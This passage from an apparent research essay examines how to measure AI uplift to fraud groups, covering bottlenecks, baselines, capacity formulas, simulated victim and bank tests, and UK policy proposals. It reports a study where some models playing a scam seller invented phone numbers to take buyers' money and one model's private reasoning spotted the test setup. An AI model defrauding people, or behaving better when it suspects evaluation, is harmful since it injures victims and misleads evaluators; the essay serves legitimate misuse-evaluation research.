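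The clearest sign of a bottleneck is a queue in front of it. For example, when the pirated-software seller OEMPay could not take customers' payments, it told its advertisers to stop sending customers. Investigators could look for similar messages in fraud cases, such as a manager telling callers to delay victims who are ready to pay.

Where records are missing, evaluators have to rely on experts. Rodriguez and colleagues asked their experts for ranges instead of single figures, and for the least that a sophisticated attacker would need. A second expert either made separate estimates or commented on the first expert's. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes another check, in which researchers put three false estimates into a ransomware scenario and warned the reviewing expert that some values might be false. All three times, the expert's comments were closer to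 the original estimate than to the false one. One expert and three values are very little evidence, and the warning probably helped, but the check is easy enough to repeat with bank investigators.

### A web search or a hired specialist

The choice of baseline can change the result as much as the choice of stage. Suppose a group needs a working website for a fake investment company, and values its members' time at £20 an hour. The figures in this table are invented.

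| Option | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and 40 hours of a member's time | £800 | 10% | £8,000 |
| Hired specialist | £2,000 | 70% | £2,857 |
| AI system (£50) and 10 hours of a member's time | £250 | 40% | £625 |

The AI system makes success about 13 times cheaper and four times as likely as a web search does. It is also cheaper than the specialist, by a factor of less than five, but much less reliable. A group that can keep trying would choose the AI system, but a group whose failed attempt would alert the police might prefer to pay the specialist.

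The main argument for the specialist baseline is that organised groups already hire programmers and launderers. A comparison with web search therefore counts help the group could have bought as uplift from the model. Experts sometimes compare a model with what attackers can buy without being asked to. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), one expert had to judge how much a model that could solve a particular hacking task would help an attacker. The expert was unsure whether it would be more useful than the attacker's "existing tools + products they can buy".

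Evaluators can also use a specialist's price as a common unit for different kinds of help. They can compare £2,000 saved on a website with £2,000 saved on a forged document, which they can't do in the same way with grades for answer quality.

One argument against this baseline is that nobody has a reliable price list. Sellers on criminal markets advertise prices that buyers may never pay, and some sellers deliver nothing. The advertised fee also leaves out the time spent finding a specialist and the risk that the specialist informs on the group. Evaluators cannot hire criminals to measure their skill. They can use legitimate professionals instead, as Google DeepMind did with its own security staff, but a salaried professional with a legal employer may work very differently from a forger.

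Access is a bigger problem, because a specialist the offender cannot find is not a valid baseline, however low the fee. For a lone beginner, web search is probably more realistic, and it also lets every evaluator use the same baseline.

Neither baseline accounts for the AI offenders already have. The cyber risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* start from a world with no significant use of AI, which is the right comparison for measuring how much AI has added overall. But a developer deciding whether to release a new AI model needs to know what it adds to the open models anyone can already download. Specialists use those models too, which may already have lowered what they charge.

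The most suitable baseline seems to be the best alternative to the tested model that the chosen offender can realistically get. For an established group that will often be a specialist, and for a beginner it will be a search engine or a free model. Publishing results against both baselines would show readers how much the measured uplift depends on which one is used.

### People, hours and attempts

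The capacity model takes quantities as inputs, so a grade for answer quality does not fit into it. Three quantities would be particularly useful: how many people the crime needs, how many hours each victim takes, and how many attempts the group can make in a week. Rodriguez and colleagues propose similar measures for cyberattacks, including how long a task takes compared with how long it takes a person without AI, and how easily the system can repeat the task against other targets.

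Suppose six people each spend 40 hours a week talking to victims, and each victim takes eight hours. They can handle 30 victims a week. If an AI system cuts the time to two hours, the same six people can handle 120, or two people can handle the original 30 with time to spare. A group with too few receiving accounts would gain nothing from handling more victims, but it might well cut its staff to two, because four fewer people could then inform on it. If an evaluation measures hours per victim, readers can work out both the added capacity and the possible cut in staff.

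Attempts need more care. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the harm that AI adds as

added harm = N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀

Here N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that each succeeds and h is the harm per success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. In the first row of the fraud group's table, N₀ is 120 conversations and P₀ is 50 ÷ 120, or about 0.42. If each success costs a victim £1,000, the monthly harm is £50,000. Tripling N while keeping P the same would add £100,000. But the group can still receive only 50 payments, so P falls to 50 ÷ 360, or about 0.14, and the added harm is zero. The formula is correct, but it gives the wrong answer if the evaluator measures P at a small scale and assumes it holds at a large one.

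Results can also be negative, for example when people spend longer correcting an AI system's work than it would have taken to do it themselves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

### Simulated victims and simulated banks

Evaluators can safely test some stages of fraud with volunteers or simulations. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten AI models act as a seller who offers free patio furniture online and asks the buyer to pay for delivery in advance. The same model played the buyer, under one of four personalities ranging from credulous to guarded. The seller's instructions described the task plainly, without tricks to get around safeguards.

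The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), and the computing cost about 2.5 cents per payment. When the seller went along with the scam, guarded buyers paid in 21% of conversations, while the other three types of buyer paid in 87–92%.

Squire classified each conversation by what happened to the buyer's money. OpenAI's model and two of Anthropic's rarely or never refused, but they nearly always agreed to let the guarded buyer pay on delivery, so the buyer lost nothing. A count of refusals would have missed this. Averages across models can mislead too, because an offender can choose the most willing one. Moonshot's Kimi got money from the guarded buyer in 63% of conversations, often by inventing a phone number, while xAI's Grok refused every time.

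Squire concludes that the constraint is models' willingness, not their capability. That fairly describes the conversation stage, but the instructions gave the seller four payment accounts. As Squire acknowledges, a real scam also needs a listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. Making conversations almost free would not help the invented group that can receive only 50 payments. The payment rates are also weak evidence about real people, since the buyers were models that knew they were in a simulation.

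The romance-baiting experiment, which used human volunteers, avoids that last problem. Other stages would need different tests, and the table suggests some.

| Stage | Possible safe test | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Consenting volunteers or simulated victims | Whether people would hand over their savings |
| Receiving payments | A bank's test system with invented customers | How banks and offenders adapt to each other |
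| Coordinating money mules | Volunteers who pass on small sums | Fear of arrest or violence |
| Routine administration | An agent that runs a simulated business for several weeks | Police raids and dishonest suppliers |
| Recruiting corrupt insiders | Role play only | Whether real employees would accept or report an offer |

The bank test would fill the largest gap in existing evaluations. A bank could run a copy of its systems, including its fraud detection, with no connection to real accounts. The useful measure would be how much money the agent could have received before the bank froze the agent's accounts, not how many accounts it opened.

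For the mule test, researchers could give volunteers small sums and let them pass the money on or keep it. Half would take instructions from a person and half from an AI agent. The researchers could compare how much money arrived for each hour of human work. This would measure how well an agent handles the messages and reminders. It would reveal little about loyalty, because a volunteer who keeps €10 doesn't risk retaliation from a gang.

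Simulations also have to look real to the model, because it may behave better in a suspected test than it would for a real offender. In nine of Squire's conversations, Claude Opus's private reasoning cited a payment address ending in "example.com" as a sign that the situation was artificial.

### What only the field can show

Researchers can look in criminal markets for signs that port workers have become easier to bribe or mules harder to find, changes they cannot measure in a laboratory. The price of a service is most informative when considered together with the amount sold.

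| Price | Amount sold | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Supply has grown, perhaps because AI made the service easier to provide |
| Rises | Rises | Demand has grown, perhaps because AI loosened another stage |
| Rises | Falls | Supply has shrunk, perhaps because banks or police improved |
| Falls | Falls | Demand has shrunk |

If AI let many fraud groups hold three times as many conversations, the groups would compete for the same receiving accounts, and money mules could ask for higher commissions. Rising commissions might therefore be an early sign that AI had helped with conversation, even though it had not affected the supply of accounts. If AI instead made accounts easier to get, commissions should fall while the number of mule accounts grew.

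Other causes can produce the same patterns, so prices work best for checking a prediction that evaluators have already made. The prices should come from completed deals, which researchers may find in seized messages.

A rise in job adverts for money mules is hard to interpret, because it could mean that gangs are growing or that fewer people reply to each advert. Banks have better figures, such as the number of new mule accounts they find each month and the number of payments each account received. If the number of accounts rises while payments per account fall, gangs may be recruiting faster only to replace the accounts they lose.

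Case files can show how many people a group employed for each victim, which is the best field check on a claim that AI saves labour. They often reach researchers years after the crime, whereas records of how people use AI are available sooner. The UK AI Security Institute analyses anonymised, open-source usage data for signs of misuse, and this could show the stages at which people ask AI for help. Such data would probably miss a group that runs a model on its own computers.

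### The Turing Institute's proposal

In 2025, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed that police do some of this mapping. Their report with Lancaster University, *AI and Serious Online Crime*, called for an AI Crime Taskforce inside the National Crime Agency (NCA). According to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025), the taskforce would map "bottlenecks in the criminal adoption of AI tools" and keep a central database of the tools criminals misuse. The report also urged the AI Security Institute to make fraud an immediate priority in its testing.

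Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* reports that the researchers wanted police intelligence to inform AI evaluations systematically, with the stated aim of making models less willing to comply with criminal requests. Such intelligence would help evaluators write realistic requests, but it would not by itself show which requests matter most to a group's income.

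A bottleneck in adopting AI is also different from a bottleneck in committing crime. Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that full automation cost more than trafficked labour. Cheaper models would remove that obstacle to adoption, but the scam's income might still depend on how much money its launderers could handle. A useful map needs to cover both kinds of bottleneck.

The NCA told the technology news site The Stack that it would closely examine the recommendations. In October 2025, a minister said that a group of senior justice officials was "actively considering" a collective response to AI-enabled crime, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

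The closest thing to the taskforce is PoliceAI, a national centre that the government launched in June 2026 with £75 million over three years. *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* (2026) says a new Policing AI Threat Hub will lead the police response to AI-enabled crime, including deepfake intimate images. But most of the announcement concerns police use of AI, and it does not mention mapping criminals' bottlenecks. The College of Policing, not the NCA, hosts the centre. Its planned public register will list AI tools that police use, whereas the Turing researchers wanted a database of tools that criminals misuse.

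The fraud-testing part of the proposal has progressed further. Mai and colleagues at the AI Security Institute published their fraud evaluation in February 2026, although it is unclear whether the proposal influenced it.

The Online Crime Centre, due to open in April 2026, may be better placed to do the mapping. It would bring together police, intelligence agencies and private companies to share data on fraud (Markson, 2026, *Home Office and NCA to lead new online crime squad*). If those companies include banks, the centre could compare the victims' side of a case with the accounts that received the money. Its announced purpose is to disrupt fraud, so somebody would have to ask it to produce estimates for AI evaluators.

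### Secrecy, law and small samples

Secrecy would make the mapping difficult even with a willing partner. Banks do not want to reveal how they detect money mules, and police cannot freely share evidence from a live case. Each organisation could instead release only a range for each stage, such as "between two and five payments per account". These ranges are often enough to identify the scarcest stage without revealing how anyone measured it.

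Experiments with conversations raise fewer legal problems than experiments with forged documents. As Mai and colleagues explain, the British offence of fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and an intent to gain or to cause loss. A harmless experiment with consenting volunteers is therefore unlikely to meet that definition. But making and possessing articles for use in fraud are separate offences, so anyone testing forged documents would need legal advice and the bank's permission.

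In November 2025, the British government was proposing a legal defence for people who test whether AI models produce child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent or extreme pornography, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Crime* (2025). The answer did not list fraud.

Ethics limits realism in other ways. Volunteers who knew every detail of a deception in advance would not be deceived, so researchers have to withhold some details when they ask for consent and explain them afterwards. They can also keep the possible loss small, exclude recent victims of fraud, and let anyone leave at any time. Each precaution makes the volunteers less like the people fraudsters prefer to target.

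Small samples are a common weakness of uplift trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of weapons-related tasks, including three with eight, ten and 30 participants. The ten-person study, with five people in each group, found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to be conclusive.

Choosing a better outcome measure can reduce the number of participants a trial needs. Suppose 20% of people complete a task without AI and 30% complete it with AI. A trial would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the researchers measured hours instead, and AI cut the average from ten to six with a standard deviation of four, they would need only 17 people in each group. Hours per victim would therefore be a practical measure as well as a relevant one, if the effect is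 that large.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most studies of this kind will recruit college students. Recruiting more students would not make the sample more like career criminals. Because trials are slow and soon out of date, the paper suggests using rigorous trials to develop cheaper, repeatable tests. For fraud, a large trial might establish how well an agent's performance with simulated victims predicts its performance with people. Evaluators could then use the simulation for each new model and run another trial only occasionally.

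### How much to publish

A study that identifies which stage most limits a crime could help offenders as well as police. An established fraud group probably already knows that it is short of accounts. The greater risk is that someone who sells criminal tools learns where demand is highest, or that a detailed report of a bank test reveals which checks failed.

Researchers differ on how much to publish. Mai and colleagues withhold their detailed map of the stages and share their questions and grading rules only with verified researchers who ask. Squire published everything, arguing that the delivery scam is already public knowledge and that nobody could reproduce the results otherwise. Squire also notes that future models may recognise the test if the published conversations end up in their training data, so later versions should keep some scenarios private.

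Both choices seem reasonable given what each study contained. Evaluators who test a bottleneck could publish their method and broad results, including the fact that accounts are scarcer than victims, which researchers have said in print since at least 2011. They should tell a bank first how an agent got past its checks, and probably tell no one else until the bank has fixed the weakness.
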